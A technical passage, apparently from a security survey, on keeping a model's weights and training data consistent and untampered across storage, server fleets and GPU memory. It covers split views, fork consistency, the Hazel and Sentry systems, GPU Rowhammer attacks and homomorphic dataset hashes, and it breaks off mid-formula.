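Whether a developer sends out patches or complete files, every machine that runs the model should end up with the same weights. Reading doesn't change a Merkle tree, so a thousand machines can check their chunks against one 32-byte root at the same time without contacting each other. It is harder to make sure they all use the same root.

### Half the servers on version 7, half on version 8

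Suppose a developer runs copies of a model on 1,000 servers and releases version 8 to fix a weakness in version 7's safeguards. When a server starts, it reads a small signed file on the shared storage that gives the current version and its root. An attacker who controls the storage gives 500 servers the file for version 8 and the other 500 the old file for version 7. Every signature and inclusion proof is valid, so no server reports an error. This is called a split view, in which readers receive different versions that each look current.

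If the developer's system sends each request to a random server, anyone who knows the weakness can repeat a request until it reaches version 7. Five attempts have a 97 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. Even if only 10 of the 1,000 servers have the old version, 500 attempts have a 99 per cent chance. An attacker therefore has a good reason to leave the old version on only a few servers, where a developer who tests the correction with a few requests will probably see only version 8.

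Accelerators that share a single copy of the model can also load different versions. A large model is spread across several accelerators, and each loads only its own part. If four of them load parts of version 7 and four load parts of version 8, the result is a model that nobody has trained or tested. A single program that checked all the parts against one root would detect this, but here each accelerator checks its own part against the root it received. The accelerators that share a copy should therefore compare roots before they start.

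### Fork consistency

In *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004) studied split views in a file system that stores source code on a server its users don't trust. According to MIT's *6.5840 2024 Lecture 21* (2024), similar ideas appear in Git and in blockchains.

Li and colleagues first describe a simple version. The server keeps a list of every read and change. The user who performs an operation signs it together with the complete history before it. Before each new operation, the user's program downloads the list, checks the signatures and confirms that the user's own last operation is still there.

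Applied to weights, with A as the developer's release program and B as a machine that loads them, an attack would look like this:

```
history that A sees:   A saves 7 → B loads 7 → A saves 8
history that B sees:   A saves 7 → B loads 7 → B loads 7 again
```

The storage server has hidden version 8 from B. Neither history is now a continuation of the other, and A and B will each sign only continuations of their own. If A later saves version 9, A's signature will cover a history that includes version 8 and lacks B's last load. B would notice this immediately if it saw version 9, so the server also has to hide that version and everything A does afterward. Under this property, called fork consistency, a dishonest server can show two users different histories, but neither user can then see a later operation by the other without detecting the attack.

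Downloading the whole history each time would be far too slow, so in the practical version each user signs the root of a hash tree over their files, along with a list of version numbers for all users. With an honest server, these lists form a sequence in which no number goes down. After a fork, A may have signed "A 3, B 1" while B has signed "A 2, B 2". A's list has the higher number for A and B's list has the higher number for B, so neither list can come before the other, and anyone who sees both can tell that the server showed the two users different histories.

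Fork consistency helps only if users who were shown different versions eventually see something from each other. Programmers who share source code do, because they work on each other's changes. Servers that only load weights and sign nothing may never see anything from each other, so the two halves of the fleet could load different versions for months without noticing.

Li and colleagues call fork consistency the strongest integrity possible without a trusted party online. If user A saves a file and disconnects before user B connects, and B cannot otherwise know that A was there, the server can discard A's change undetected. The machines in a fleet must therefore compare what they have received or query a common source.

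A monitoring program can detect servers running different versions by having each of the 1,000 servers regularly report its version number and root. A full round of reports takes up about 40 KB. The program has to treat a missing report as a failure, since an attacker who controls the network could block the reports that would reveal the difference. Comparing reports can't detect an attacker who gives version 7 to every server, because the reports would all agree.

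Li and colleagues suggest using a trusted machine as a common source, which updates one file through SUNDR every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that any fork between them is at most five seconds old. A stronger option is to move the small part of the server that orders operations to a trusted machine, which prevents forks altogether. This machine is the trusted anchor from the earlier sections, except that all readers must use the same one.

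### Ways to distribute the root

A developer can send the root with each job. The scheduler, the program that starts the servers, includes the root in their instructions, so the servers don't have to read it from storage. But a server that nobody restarts will keep running the old version. The system can therefore attach the expected root to every request, so that a server with different weights refuses to answer.

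Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, describe a reinforcement learning system that works in a similar way. A central trainer updates the weights, and machines in several regions use each new version to generate the answers from which the model learns. The trainer assigns every prompt to a machine together with a version, and accepts the answer only if

```
arrival time   ≤ deadline for this prompt
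version used   = version assigned
hash reported  = hash of that version
```

The machine reports its own hash, so a compromised machine could report the right one while using other weights. But if the attacker controls only the storage, the test does catch a machine that has received the wrong files.

Short-lived signatures limit both how long an attacker can hide a release and how long a split can last. The developer can reduce the overlap between versions to the difference between the servers' clocks by signing version 7 as valid until noon and version 8 as valid from noon. Servers load version 8 in advance and switch at noon, while any server that the attacker has cut off from the update stops running.

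Servers can also query a replicated service such as Nimble for the current version. If 1,000 servers each query it once a minute, it receives about 17 queries a second, far fewer than it can handle. A public log is slower but open to outsiders, so customers could use it to confirm that they are getting the same version as everyone else, which a service inside the company can't show them.

| Source of the root | How long a server may use the old root after a change | If the server can't reach the source |
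|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, at the start of a job | Until the next restart | It can't start |
| Attached to every request | Until the next request | It has nothing to answer |
| Signature valid for ten minutes | Up to 10 minutes | It stops when the signature expires |
| Replicated service, asked every minute | Up to 1 minute | It has to stop at the next query |
| Public log, countersigned within 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes, if it keeps checking | It stops when the countersignature is too old |

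Attaching the root to requests seems best for a fleet that one company runs, because it needs no clock and catches a stale server at the first request. It relies on the machines that route requests, so the attacker must not be able to compromise them.

### Two valid roots during a staged release

Developers often deliberately run two versions at once. They may install version 8 on 10 servers, then on 100, and on all 1,000 only if nothing goes wrong. During the rollout, both versions' Merkle roots are valid, and a monitoring program that expects identical roots would raise constant false alarms.

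If the developer puts both roots on the list of permitted versions, an attacker can choose which servers get which version, and could keep version 7 on 990 servers after the release was supposed to be complete. The record in the trusted anchor should instead assign one root to each group of servers, such as version 8 to servers 1–10 and version 7 to the rest. Each server then has only one valid root, and the monitoring program compares roots within a group. When the developer moves to the next stage, a new record replaces the old one.

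Reinforcement learning goes through such a transition at every step. In AuroraRL, a machine downloads the next update while it is still working with the old version. When the download is complete, the trainer sends a command to switch, and the machine does so between two batches, so it never generates an answer from half-updated weights. The trainer gives new work only to machines that have the latest version, or that have the previous version with the update ready and switch before starting.

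Each update also specifies the version it builds on, and a machine applies it only to that version. AuroraRL adds differences to the old weights, so applying an update twice would give wrong values. A machine that has fallen behind applies the missing updates in order. For an 8-billion-parameter model, ten missed updates total about 2 GB, compared with 15.6 GB for the full weights.

### Old copies on local disks

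Servers often keep a copy of the weights on a local disk to restart quickly. A server that was off when version 8 came out still has version 7 when it restarts, with a complete and correct tree. It should therefore get the current root before looking for local files that match. It should also store those files under their root instead of a name like "current", so that an old copy can't be mistaken for the new one.

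Once a server has the right root, it doesn't matter where the data comes from. Li and colleagues point out that, after a disaster, a SUNDR server can recover files from its users' caches even if it doesn't trust the users, because everyone checks the data anyway. Servers could likewise copy weights from each other, which would reduce the load on central storage when 1,000 of them need 800 GB at once.

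In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of volunteers' machines. Relay servers sent each new checkpoint to these machines in shards. Each machine reassembled the shards, computed one SHA-256 hash of the whole checkpoint and compared it with the trainer's hash. If the hashes differed, the machine waited for the next checkpoint, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.

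A Merkle tree would have provided a hash for each shard, so a machine could have rejected a bad shard at once and fetched it again from another volunteer. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against exchanges between volunteers, mainly because these would have revealed the volunteers' network addresses and exposed them to attacks from one another. They used relays instead, which they had to trust because the reference hash travelled through them too. A dishonest relay could have sent an old checkpoint with its old hash.

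### Loading onto a different number of accelerators

Wan and colleagues found at ByteDance that the machines loading a checkpoint often divide it differently from the machines that wrote it. The Merkle root stays valid because it commits to the stored files, not to how the loading machines divide them. But a loading machine may need small pieces of many chunks.

A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix of 16-bit weights, stored row by row, occupies 512 MiB, and each 1 MiB chunk holds 32 complete rows. If eight accelerators divide the matrix by rows, each needs 64 whole chunks. If they divide it by columns, each needs one eighth of every row, which means part of all 512 chunks. Each would have to hash the whole matrix to check its 64 MiB, so together they would hash 4 GiB instead of 512 MiB.

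They can avoid the extra work by dividing the chunks evenly. Each machine checks 64 chunks, then sends the others the columns they need over a connection that the attacker can't alter. Alternatively, one machine can do the conversion for all of them. In *Laminar* (2025), a system for reinforcement learning, the trainer sends new weights to one relay, which rearranges them for the machines that will use them and passes them along a chain of relays, one per machine.

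The rearranged files have a different root because their bytes are different. The converting machine has to check its input against the original root, then compute and sign a root for its output, and all the others have to trust the converting machine. With canonical serialization they could check the result themselves, but only after reassembling the complete tensors. The chain also creates temporary splits without any attacker, because a machine can fetch weights from its own relay at any time. One near the start of the chain may have the new version while one near the end still has the old one.

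### Hazel: one tree on the storage server

In all these methods, each reader checks its own data. *Hazel* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025) moves most of this work to the storage server. It is for data centres where many machines share drives over a network. If each machine kept its own tree over a shared drive, a write by one would make all the others' roots out of date. Two machines that wrote to neighbouring sectors (4,096-byte blocks here) would also have to agree on the sectors' parent hash.

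Hazel keeps one tree in a program that runs inside a TEE next to the drives. The drives and the administrators remain untrusted. Each machine that uses the storage has a second Hazel program, which in the tests ran on a network card with its own processor. A key service gives out the encryption keys. These components check each other's attestation when they connect, so the user's program only has to check that of the local Hazel program.

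To write data, the local program encrypts each sector and computes a MAC over it. Encryption requires an initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, random IVs would be safe for only 64.1 GB of writes per key, so the 5.6 TB checkpoint would need 88 keys. Hazel therefore takes IVs from a counter. To stop two machines from using the same IV, the key service leases each one a separate range, enough for 1 TB of writes. If 1,000 machines each write 5.6 GB every ten minutes, a lease lasts about 30 hours. These counters only keep IVs unique and don't replace the monotonic counter that protects against rollback.

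The local program sends the encrypted sector with its IV and MAC, which the drive stores in 64 extra bytes beside the sector. It also sends a keyed hash of the IV and a running message number, so nobody can replay an old message on the network.

The leaves of Hazel's tree are the IVs instead of hashes of the data, which is enough because every write uses a new IV and the MAC ties the IV to the data. If an attacker puts back an old sector, its MAC is valid but its IV doesn't match the one in the tree. An IV takes 12 bytes, so 340 of them fit into one sector, and each group of 340 has one parent hash. The server keeps everything above the IVs in memory. This takes 12.3 GB for a petabyte of storage, compared with 3.9 TB for a tree that includes the lowest level. For the 5.6 TB checkpoint, it would take about 70 MB.

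When Hazel writes a sector, it also stores a keyed hash of the sector's IV and the parent hash of its group. On a read, the server checks this value against the parent hash in memory. If they match, the server doesn't need to access the drive again. If another sector in the group has changed since the write, the parent hash is different, and the server has to fetch the group's 340 IVs and check them against the tree. Reads are therefore fastest for data that is written in long stretches and then left unchanged, such as finished weights.

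All machines that read from one Hazel server use the same tree, so the drives can't give them different contents for the same sector. But Hazel doesn't determine which version of a model a machine should load. If versions 7 and 8 are both on the drive, both pass the tree's integrity and freshness checks. An attacker who can't alter either version may still be able to make half of the machines load the wrong one, for example by changing their start-up settings. The machines still need to get the selected root from one of the sources above.

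### What Hazel costs

Chrapek and colleagues compared Hazel with the same hardware without any protection:

| Workload | Loss with full protection |
|---|---|
| Loading data for machine learning | 1–2% |
| Large reads | 1–2% |
| Sequential writes, operations per second | Less than 1% |
| IO500, a set of supercomputer storage tests | 6.3% on average |
| Random writes, operations per second | 66% |

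Random writes are slow because each one changes a different group of IVs. The server has to write the previous group back to the drive, read the new group and then write the data, which makes three transfers instead of one. This matters little for weights because a group covers about 1.4 MB of data, so a program that writes a shard in order uses each group 340 times before moving to the next.

The machine-learning test used two image models and files of about 140 MB. The benchmark simulated up to 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs by requesting data at the rate they would have used it. This is a reasonable way to test storage, but it covers only the reading of training data. Chrapek and colleagues did not test writing a checkpoint or loading one onto many accelerators.

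Hazel's tests also used only one client machine, connected directly to one storage server with a single protected drive. Hazel's main purpose is to let many machines share storage without coordinating, but no test had two machines competing for the tree or for counter ranges. In separate measurements of the tree, the slowest updates took much longer as more threads worked on it, and small writes could arrive faster than it could process them, which suggests the tree might become a bottleneck.

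Sommer and colleagues saved a 105 GB checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at 6.5 GB/s, as fast as an ordinary file system without protection, and loaded it at 11.5 GB/s, within 2.3 per cent of the unprotected speed. Their system builds each file's tree only once, because files never change after the program has written them, and keeps the root in a record dated by a trusted counter. However, the drive in these tests belonged to a single virtual machine, and neither paper measured many machines writing one checkpoint to shared storage.

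### Whether delayed tree updates break freshness

Hazel confirms a write before it updates the tree. Other threads update the tree shortly afterwards, which lets them combine many changes. In their study of cloud disks, Burke and colleagues excluded designs that delay checks, because delaying them "violates freshness guarantees".

That objection applies to reads, because a program that receives data before the check may already have acted on an old block. In *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings*, Burke and colleagues found little reason to take this risk, since checking a block took about 2 microseconds and updating the tree took about 25. Hazel checks every read before returning the data and delays only the updates.

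Delayed updates cause a different problem after a crash. The drive may already have the new sector while the saved root still covers the old one, so the server can't distinguish an unfinished update from an attack. Hazel therefore records pending writes in a small trusted memory that survives a power failure. For each write, it stores the status, location, old IV and new IV. After a crash, these records identify the sectors that may differ from the tree and the two possible IVs for each. The server can then repair the tree, and it can detect tampering if a sector has any other IV.

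Chrapek and colleagues estimate that the record needs 3.5 KB. Their figures for network speed and update time give closer to 6 KB, which is still small. But they list no such memory among the test hardware and report no crash test, so this part of the design is unproven in practice.

There also seems to be a gap while the server is running. If a write has reached the drive but its tree update is still pending, memory holds the old parent hash. An attacker could then return the old sector, whose stored value would match that hash and pass the fast check. The server could prevent this by checking for pending writes before using the fast path. The design by Burke and colleagues does this, but the Hazel paper doesn't describe such a step. According to the paper, an update takes up to 40 microseconds, so the gap would hardly matter for a checkpoint that nobody reads until the save is complete.

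The delay would matter more if an attacker could prolong it. Burke and colleagues point out that a cloud company controls when each processor thread of a virtual machine runs. It could pause the thread that updates the tree, let the program continue writing, and then cause a crash, after which the machine would return to a much older root. Their design therefore makes the program wait for the tree at every forced write. In Hazel, the record of pending writes would fill up instead, and the server would have to refuse new writes until the tree caught up. Waiting is simpler for a training job because it has to wait only once per checkpoint, before it stores the new root in the anchor.

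## Checking weights at loading speed, and what can change afterwards

Hazel checks each sector before it leaves the storage server. The weights then usually travel over the network to the serving machine's network card and into its main memory. From there they cross PCIe, the link between the processor (CPU) and the GPU, into the GPU's memory. A program can hash the weights at any of these points, but the check can't detect changes that an attacker makes after that point.

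| Where the check runs | Example | Where an attacker could still alter the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Storage server | Hazel's tree | Network (unless each message carries a MAC, as in Hazel), main memory, PCIe, GPU memory |
| Network card | Hazel's local program | Main memory, PCIe, GPU memory |
| CPU | dm-verity, signing tools | Main memory, PCIe, GPU memory |
| GPU | Sentry | GPU memory |

The attacker assumed so far controls the storage but can't alter the machines' memory. Against this attacker, a check on the CPU is enough if the program then uses the same copy it hashed. If the program instead reads the file again to load it, the attacker can return the current version for the first read and last month's for the second, so the check succeeds and the GPU runs the old model. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. The operating system usually keeps a small file in memory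 after the first read and reuses that copy, but 800 GB of weights may not fit.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect moves data from a drive or network card straight into GPU memory, which avoids an extra copy in main memory but means a program on the CPU can't hash the data on the way. The CPU could read the file separately, but that doubles the reading and allows the attack just described. The check therefore has to run on the network card or the GPU.

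At the 11.5 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues measured for loading a checkpoint, 800 GB of weights would load in 70 seconds, but one CPU core hashing 1 GB/s would need over 13 minutes to check them. With a Merkle tree, 12 such cores could split the work and keep up, whereas a single SHA-256 hash of the whole file has to process the data in sequence.

### Sentry: hashing the weights on the GPU

Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to hash a model after it has arrived in GPU memory. A GPU runs thousands of threads (small streams of instructions) at once, and Sentry divides the tree among them:

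1. Each thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes.
2. Each thread then hashes two neighbouring hashes into one. A group of up to 512 threads repeats this in fast shared memory until it has reduced 1,024 hashes to one.
3. The groups' results become the input for another round of step 2, until only the root is left.

The 800 GB of weights would make about 98 million blocks, and three rounds of step 2 would reduce them to a root.

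PyTorch puts each tensor wherever it finds free memory, which causes a complication. Gan and Ghodsi tried three approaches to dealing with this. The table gives the extra memory each approach needed for GPT2-XL, a language model that takes up 8,623 MB.

| Layout | Method | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copy all tensors into one continuous stretch of memory and hash that | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Build a tree for each tensor, then combine the roots | 54 MB |
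| In-place | Use a lookup table to tell each thread where its block starts and ends | 54 MB |

The in-place layout was the fastest in most tests. The coalesced layout would need another 800 GB of GPU memory in the running example, which rules it out. The per-layer layout is slow for models with many small tensors. It took longer on the image model ResNet152, which has 932 layers by Gan and Ghodsi's count, than on VGG19, which has 38 layers but 2.4 times as many weights. But only this layout produces a hash for each layer, which a developer needs to locate a change.

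The layouts divide the data at different points, so they generally give different roots for the same model. The signer and the verifier therefore have to use the same layout. The published algorithms hash only the tensors' bytes, so a developer has to protect the names, shapes and data types separately.

### What the speedups of 11 to 269 times mean

Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. Hashing with the in-place layout on this GPU was 11 to 269 times as fast as Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD processor.

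The highest figure, 269, comes from hashing GPT2-XL with SHA3, a newer hash function than SHA-256. The GPU's advantage is much smaller with SHA-256, because modern Intel and AMD processors have special instructions that speed it up. With that function, the A6000 was at most 30 times as fast as the CPU, and an A100, a data-centre GPU, was at most 52 times as fast. The 269 figure is irrelevant to a developer who can choose the hash function, because they should compare the GPU with the fastest secure option on the CPU.

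Even the lower figures partly reflect the choice of baseline. The CPU program apparently hashed each model in one long sequence, while the GPU built a tree. A 64-core processor could build the same tree in parallel, which would reduce the difference considerably.

Hashing on the GPU is still fast in absolute terms. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL on a CPU takes up to 26 seconds. If that figure is for SHA3, the GPU took about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 GB/s. At that rate, eight GPUs each holding 100 GB of the running example could check all of it in just over a second.

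That estimate goes far beyond the tests. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights, 1/250 as many as the model in the example, and it fitted on one GPU. GPUDirect ran only in a compatibility mode that passes data through main memory, so the tests didn't cover the direct path that Gan and Ghodsi designed the system to use.

Sentry can also sign a model on the GPU, which takes about 9 milliseconds for a single hash. To do this, it copies the private key into GPU memory. Sending the 32-byte root to a separate machine that holds the key would be safer.

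### A framework that also aims to attest the check

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, also moves hashing to the GPU. Its design would use Intel's TDX Connect to bring the GPU into the same TEE as the program on the CPU. The hardware could then attest that the check took place, which Sentry doesn't do.

Most of this is a proposal. The paper includes code for computing SHA-384 hashes on Intel GPUs and for loading models in PyTorch, but its table lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities. It states that checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, and elsewhere that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but reports no measured times for either claim. The second figure would mean over 1,000 GB/s, more than ten times the speed estimated above for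 Sentry.

The published code also leaves open the gap the design is supposed to close. The PyTorch loader reads the model file, hashes it on the GPU, and then reads the file again to load the model into main memory. An attacker who controls the storage can return different data the second time. When a model is too large for the GPU's memory, the framework loads one chunk at a time, hashes it and deletes it, so the weights that run must come from another read. A model of that size has to run on several GPUs anyway, so each GPU could hash its own part, keep it in memory and run from that copy.

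### Weights that change on loading

The weights in GPU memory may differ from the stored ones even without tampering. A loading program may round 16-bit weights to 8 bits to save memory, or rearrange them to suit the GPU's arithmetic units. The converted weights then no longer match the stored Merkle root, so the program has to hash the weights before converting them.

The GPUs may not have room for both versions of an 800 GB model. The program can avoid this problem by handling one tensor at a time:

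1. Copy the tensor into GPU memory and hash it.
2. Convert it, hash the result and delete the original.
3. After the last tensor, combine the hashes from step 1 and compare the result with the stored root. Serve users only if they match.
4. Combine the hashes from step 2 into a second root for later checks.

This works best if every tensor has its own leaf. If the program also has a verified list of the leaf hashes, it can reject a bad tensor without waiting for the last one. The second root may differ between machines with different GPUs or software, so each machine may need its own.

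### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can still alter the weights after the check without touching the storage. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This is called a Rowhammer attack, and researchers had used it against ordinary computer memory for about a decade.

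In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on a separate graphics card for the first time, flipping eight bits across four memory banks (sections of a chip) of an A6000. In their scenario, the attacker and victim take turns using the same GPU. The attacker finds a bit that flips easily, then frees the memory around it so that the victim's weights end up there.

A single bit flip can ruin a model if it hits the right bit. In the ordinary 16-bit format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues found that one such flip reduced an image model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. They reported the worst of 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all accuracy on average. Flips in the less important bits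 of a weight had almost no effect.

A simple remedy at the time was to enable error-correcting code (ECC), which was off in these tests. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory controller repair small errors. On the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two. With three, it may handle the error as a single flip and change the wrong bit.

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found a way to activate the attacking rows much more often. They got 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four GPU models, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With ECC turned on in an A6000, they still caused 94 errors that it could detect but not correct, and one that it missed. A detected error shuts the GPU down until someone resets it, so ECC mostly turns tampering into an outage. But programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after detection and can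 use the corrupted data in that time.

They also used these errors to take control of the host machine by corrupting the tables that determine which memory a program may access. This is worse than damaging a weight, because the attacker can then also alter the program that checks the weights.

So far these attacks have worked only on some hardware. *GPUThor* caused no flips on the cards it tested with HBM2 or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6, and *GPUHammer* caused none on an A100. These results are encouraging for data-centre GPUs for large models, which generally use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but a different access pattern might still work, as one did against ECC.

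### Rehashing, error correction and protected memory

Storage checks can't detect any of these changes, so protecting weights during use takes a separate measure.

| Remedy | One flipped bit | Three flips close together | Old weights copied back into GPU memory | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehash every 30 seconds | Detected at the next pass | Detected at the next pass | Detected if the reference root is current | Roughly 0.1 to 4% of GPU time (estimate) |
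| ECC | Corrected | May be missed | Missed | 3 to 10% slower, about 6.5% of memory |
| NVIDIA's confidential computing | Not detected, but other customers can't share the GPU | Same | Blocks other software from writing | Mainly slower transfers to the GPU |
| MACs with version numbers | Detected when read | Detected when read | Detected when read | Under 1% in one design for special-purpose chips |

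The 30-second interval comes from a sample command in the Intel framework, which includes no measurement of the overhead. At Sentry's estimated 90 GB/s, a GPU would spend 1.1 seconds of every 30 rehashing its 100 GB. If it could hash at the memory bandwidth of an NVIDIA H100, about 3,000 GB/s, it would need a thirtieth of a second. The main weakness is that users may receive answers from a damaged model for up to 30 seconds. Rehashing also suits only weights that stay fixed, because each update during training makes the reference root out of date.

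ECC works continuously and repairs most random faults without a reload. The overhead in the table comes from the *GPUHammer* tests of machine-learning programs. An operator can also monitor the count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may reveal an attack, but *GPUThor* warns that the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. ECC uses no secret key, so it does not protect against a program that writes false weights in the normal way.

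Confidential computing extends a TEE from the CPU to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after a successful attestation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the hardware encrypts and authenticates all transfers over PCIe. A program inside the CPU's TEE can therefore check the weights and send them to the GPU without letting an attacker change them on the way. The multi-customer attack in *GPUHammer* also fails because one customer gets the whole GPU.

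Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the Blackwell-generation B100 adds memory encryption, but no cloud company offered a B100 in confidential mode for the paper's tests. The more recent *CloakLM* (2026) says that weights are unencrypted in the memory of both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, protected only by access control. It argues that encryption would slow every memory access too much. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) relies instead on HBM being resistant to common physical attack tools.

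Encryption alone would not stop bit flips. The usual method for encrypting memory combines each bit of data with one bit of a secret pad, so flipping a bit of the encrypted weight flips the same bit of the decrypted one. Detecting the change requires a MAC.

### Version numbers instead of a tree

Like a MAC on a disk, a MAC in memory doesn't stop replay. Secure processors such as Intel SGX therefore give every 64-byte block a version number that rises with each write:

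```
encrypted block = data ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version)
tag             = MAC(key, encrypted block ‖ address ‖ version)
```

Here ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and AES generates the pad. SGX uses 56-bit version numbers, which would take up 87.5 GB for 800 GB of weights. They don't fit on the chip, so they have to be stored with the data in untrusted memory, where a Merkle tree has to protect them from replay. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports that such general-purpose schemes slow a neural-network accelerator by 20 to 30 per cent.

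MgX removes the tree by relying on the order in which a neural-network accelerator moves data. A general processor may write any block at any time, but the accelerator moves whole tensors in a known order, so it can calculate the current version number from a few on-chip counters, such as one for the model and one for the input. For example, the model counter might rise from 7 to 8 when the chip loads new weights. If an attacker then puts back a block from the old model, the check fails because the block's tag matches version 7 instead of 8. Writes to the same address must never reuse a version number, and each read must use the number from the latest write.

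Hua and colleagues reported an overhead of less than 1 per cent. Their idea is the same as giving all blocks of a full checkpoint one version number, with the chip's counters as the trusted anchor. These counters don't need to survive a power loss, since the memory contents don't either. After a restart, the machine must reload the weights from storage and still needs the current Merkle root to check them.

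Later designs differ in where they keep the version numbers and tags. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), TNPU stores one table of version numbers for tensors in the CPU's secure memory. A tree is still needed to protect that table, but it is much smaller.

Once the version numbers are dealt with, the tags become the main source of overhead. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5 per cent to memory traffic. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the tags of all blocks in a layer into one, and uses a single on-chip tag for all the model's weights. It combines tags with ⊕, which gives the same result in any order. If each tag covered only its block's contents, an attacker could therefore rearrange the blocks undetected. SeDA prevents this by including the address, version, layer number and block number in every tag.

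With one tag per layer, the chip can't finish the check until it has read the whole layer, and by then it may have used some of the weights. It therefore has to withhold the model's answer until the check is complete.

SeDA reduced the performance overhead by about 12 per cent in simulations of a server chip and a phone chip. A follow-up paper, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), reported a similar gain in speed and 87.6 per cent better energy efficiency than earlier designs, also in simulation. SeDA's simulated server chip was modelled on Google's first TPU and read memory at 20 GB/s. A GPU that reads 3,000 GB/s would have to decrypt and check data 150 times as fast.

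## Commitments to training data

Training data reaches the GPU by the same route as weights, but jobs read it in shuffled order. Between runs, developers also filter it, extend it and combine it with other collections. A commitment to a dataset has to allow for these reads and edits and still reveal changes that the developer didn't make.

### Why shuffling changes a Merkle root

Take a dataset of four records, a to d, with leaf hashes ha to hd. Leaving out the prefixes that separate leaves from parents, a program that hashes the records in two different orders gets:

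```
order a, b, c, d     root = H( H(ha ‖ hb) ‖ H(hc ‖ hd) )
order c, a, d, b     root = H( H(hc ‖ ha) ‖ H(hd ‖ hb) )
```

A job that hashed records in the order it trained on them would get a new root on every pass, even though the records are the same.

The developer can avoid this by numbering the records once, committing to that order and shuffling only the numbers. If the shuffled list begins with 2, the job requests record 2 and receives c, along with hd and the parent of ha and hb. It then checks against the root that c is at position 2, so the storage can't substitute another genuine record. The storage also can't omit a record undetected, because the job tracks which numbers it has yet to read.

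A checkpoint then needs only the random seed that produced the shuffled list and the number of records read so far. Those values apply to only one version of the dataset, so the checkpoint should also include the dataset's root.

Adding a record at the end changes only one path in the tree. Removing record b is harder, because c and d move up and nearly every later hash changes. Replacing b with a "deleted" marker is easier. For data from several providers, the developer can build a small tree over the providers' roots. But if the developer merges the records into a single order, they cannot compute the new root from the providers' roots alone. Tang (2016), in *On the Impossibility of Merkle Merge Homomorphism*, proved this for all Merkle trees with a collision-resistant hash.

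### Adding hashes together

Lattice hashing makes order irrelevant by adding the records' hashes. It turns each record into a list of numbers, adds the lists position by position and discards anything carried over. In this small example, each hash has three digits, and the sum keeps only the last digit of each total:

```
h(a) = (3, 7, 1)
h(b) = (8, 5, 6)
h(c) = (4, 9, 2)
h(d) = (6, 0, 8)
sum  = (1, 1, 7)
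```

The hashes add up to the same sum in any order. To remove b, the developer subtracts its hash and gets (3, 6, 1), which is also the sum of the hashes of a, c and d. The work an update takes does not depend on the number of records in the dataset. Several machines can also hash different parts of a dataset and add their results.

Lewi, Kim and colleagues developed a homomorphic hash called LtHash for Facebook (*Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing*, 2019). According to Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019), LtHash produces a 2 KB digest made up of 16-bit numbers, and the company uses it to distribute configuration data.

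An attacker could append enough copies of a poisoned record to leave the digest unchanged. In the example, adding b ten times contributes (80, 50, 60), which leaves the sum unchanged. With 16-bit numbers, this takes 65,536 copies, according to the documentation for one LtHash library, Socket's *lukechampine.com/lthash*. The library's remedy is to hash each record together with a unique number. The loading program must also reject repeated numbers, or the attacker could repeat the record and its number together. Keeping track of a billion numbers takes 125 MB, at one bit each.

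Subtraction has a similar problem, because the LtHash code published by Meta (2025) doesn't check whether a record was ever in the set before removing it. If a program subtracts the wrong record, the resulting digest matches no real dataset, and every later check of the good data fails.

### Why a sum needs a longer digest

Gan and Ghodsi use lattice hashing for datasets in Sentry, with a 64-byte digest made up of 32 16-bit numbers. They otherwise follow Meta's code, which does not compile with fewer than 1,000 numbers. The smallest standard setting in Meta's code has 1,024 numbers, which Meta rates at "over 200 bits of security".

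For an ordinary hash, 64 bytes would be ample, since finding a collision by random trial would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A sum is weaker because an attacker can vary many records at once and needs only their total to come out right. Wagner, in *A Generalized Birthday Problem*, found a fast way to do this. With four records, it works as follows:

1. The attacker prepares a long list of variants of each record and hashes them all.
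2. The attacker pairs variants from the first two lists, keeping only pairs whose sum has the desired value in a third of its bits. The attacker does the same with the other two lists.
3. Among the surviving pairs, the attacker looks for two that together give the desired total.

Discarding most combinations early keeps the lists short. For a digest of n bits and k records, where k is a power of two, the work is roughly

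```
k × 2^( n / (1 + log₂ k) )
```

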